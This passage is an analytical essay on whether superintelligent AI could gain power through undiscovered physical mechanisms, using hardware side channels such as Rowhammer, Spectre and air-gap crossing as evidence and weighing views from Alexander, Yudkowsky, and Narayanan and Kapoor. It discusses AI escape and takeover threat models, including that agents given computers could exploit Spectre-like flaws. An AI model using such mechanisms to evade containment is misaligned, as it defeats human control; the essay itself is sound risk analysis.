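Scott Alexander's blog post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) describes an argument for high returns to intelligence that does not depend on counting cases. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from people because it could not imagine arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might have strategies as far beyond us as helicopters are beyond the chimpanzee. Alexander's examples of feats that seem like magic include crossing an air gap.

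He also gives the sceptics' answer, that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. People can already imagine starships that they cannot build, so perhaps a greater intelligence would mostly build things that we have already thought of.

Crossing an air gap is a starship in this sense, because researchers expected most of the channels to work before anyone built them. Thompson's discriminator is closer to a helicopter, because nobody could fully explain it. But specialists understood roughly what kind of effect was involved and would have recognised a working tone detector as a success.

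Alexander looked for direct evidence by asking o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, where some photographs had been taken. It located a picture of bare rocks in Nepal to within a few kilometres, but failed on a close-up of a lawn and on a college room. The result slightly reassured him, because the model seemed to use clues that people can follow, such as vegetation and sky colour. But he wondered whether everything seems like mere pattern-matching once it has happened. The same doubt applies to hardware. Specialists can now explain Spectre in a paragraph, which makes it hard to judge how surprising it should have been in 2016.

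Yudkowsky's version of the argument concerns selection. Unknown physical possibilities may be good or bad, but a rational agent will look for the good ones and ignore the rest. If the best known option is worth $c$ and an unknown one turns out to be worth $X$, an agent that can choose between them expects

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(c, X)] \ge c.$$

Suppose that $c$ is 10 and that $X$ has a 5 per cent chance of being 100 and is otherwise −20. An agent that can tell the value of $X$ before choosing expects $0.05\times100 + 0.95\times10 = 14.5$. If an agent has to commit to $X$ without knowing its value, it expects $0.05\times100 - 0.95\times20 = -14$, so it would do better to keep the known option, which is worth 10.

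An agent therefore benefits more from unknown possibilities if it can test them quickly and safely. Thompson's search had this advantage, because no string of bits could damage the chip and each test took five seconds. An agent with one chance to use an untested effect against a guarded target would lack this advantage.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that new physics can bring restrictions, as it did with the speed of light, and that if some trick allowed visible travel across the galaxy, we might expect to have seen somebody use it. He also admits that an argument from unknown possibilities seems impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to the facts, and he does not rest his case for rapid self-improvement on it. But he thinks unknown possibilities make any attempt to set limits on a smarter agent unreliable.

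In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained technologies that people could manage. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, so a system's capability and its power are separate questions. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

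The hardware cases partly support them, and the controls they recommend, which include giving each program only the permissions it needs, would also lower $p_{\text{hold}}$. Rowhammer's discoverers needed equipment that could control a memory chip directly, and the team behind the radio attack needed a transmitter and the target's circuit board. But Spectre needed only an ordinary PC, and institutions already give AI agents computers, internet access and the right to run code. For attacks that need nothing else, institutions have largely made the choices that Kapoor describes.

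### Whether new mechanisms keep arriving

Intelligence pays off persistently only if new mechanisms keep appearing, and keep being useful, as searchers become more capable. A collection of striking cases cannot establish that they will, because the cases could come from a burst of discoveries that is nearly over.

The main disclosures for memory chips were Rowhammer in 2014, RowPress in 2023 and ColumnDisturb in 2025. For processors, the disclosures of Spectre and Meltdown in 2018 led to years of variants and a few mechanisms that look new, such as mispredictions on instructions that are not branches and, in 2025, Intel's late predictor updates. Researchers are still finding new mechanisms, but three disclosures in memory and a handful in processors are too few to show whether the rate is rising or falling.

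The effort behind these discoveries has also grown. If each new class of flaw takes ten times as many tests as the last, and the capacity to run tests doubles every year, a new class turns up about every $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ years. Discoveries would then arrive at a steady rate, even as the return on each extra test fell towards zero.

Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic case for self-improvement the "intelligence fizzle", and it rests on the same arithmetic. If investing $w$ units of thinking improves a system by only $\log(w)$, then reinvesting the improvement achieves almost nothing. Starting from 1,000 units, the first round yields 6.908 and the next $\log(1{,}000 + 6.908) = 6.915$. He thinks evolution counts against this, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Results from random fuzzing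 fit the fizzle better, but they describe a fixed searcher working on a fixed target. A better searcher can make rare flaws easier to find, as Blacksmith did by finding a good way to describe hammering patterns.

The hardware also changes. Manufacturers made Rowhammer worse by shrinking memory cells, and ColumnDisturb is stronger in newer chips. Each new prediction technique in a processor adds state that might leak. Discoveries therefore keep coming partly because engineers keep building devices with new side effects, and they would come more slowly if hardware stopped changing. More intelligent designers might speed up discovery by producing new chips faster, though they might also produce chips with fewer side effects.

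Researchers could measure how much remains undiscovered in a device by searching the same hardware again with better methods. Tol and colleagues did something like this in 2025, when their learning agent found three undocumented ways to start transient execution on Intel's Skylake-X, a design that went on sale in 2017. These were new triggers for known mechanisms, so they show only that eight years of study had left smaller discoveries to be made. A stricter test, using memory, would be to check Kim and colleagues' 2014 modules for RowPress with the methods of 2023. This would show whether the effect was already present in those modules or arrived with smaller cells.
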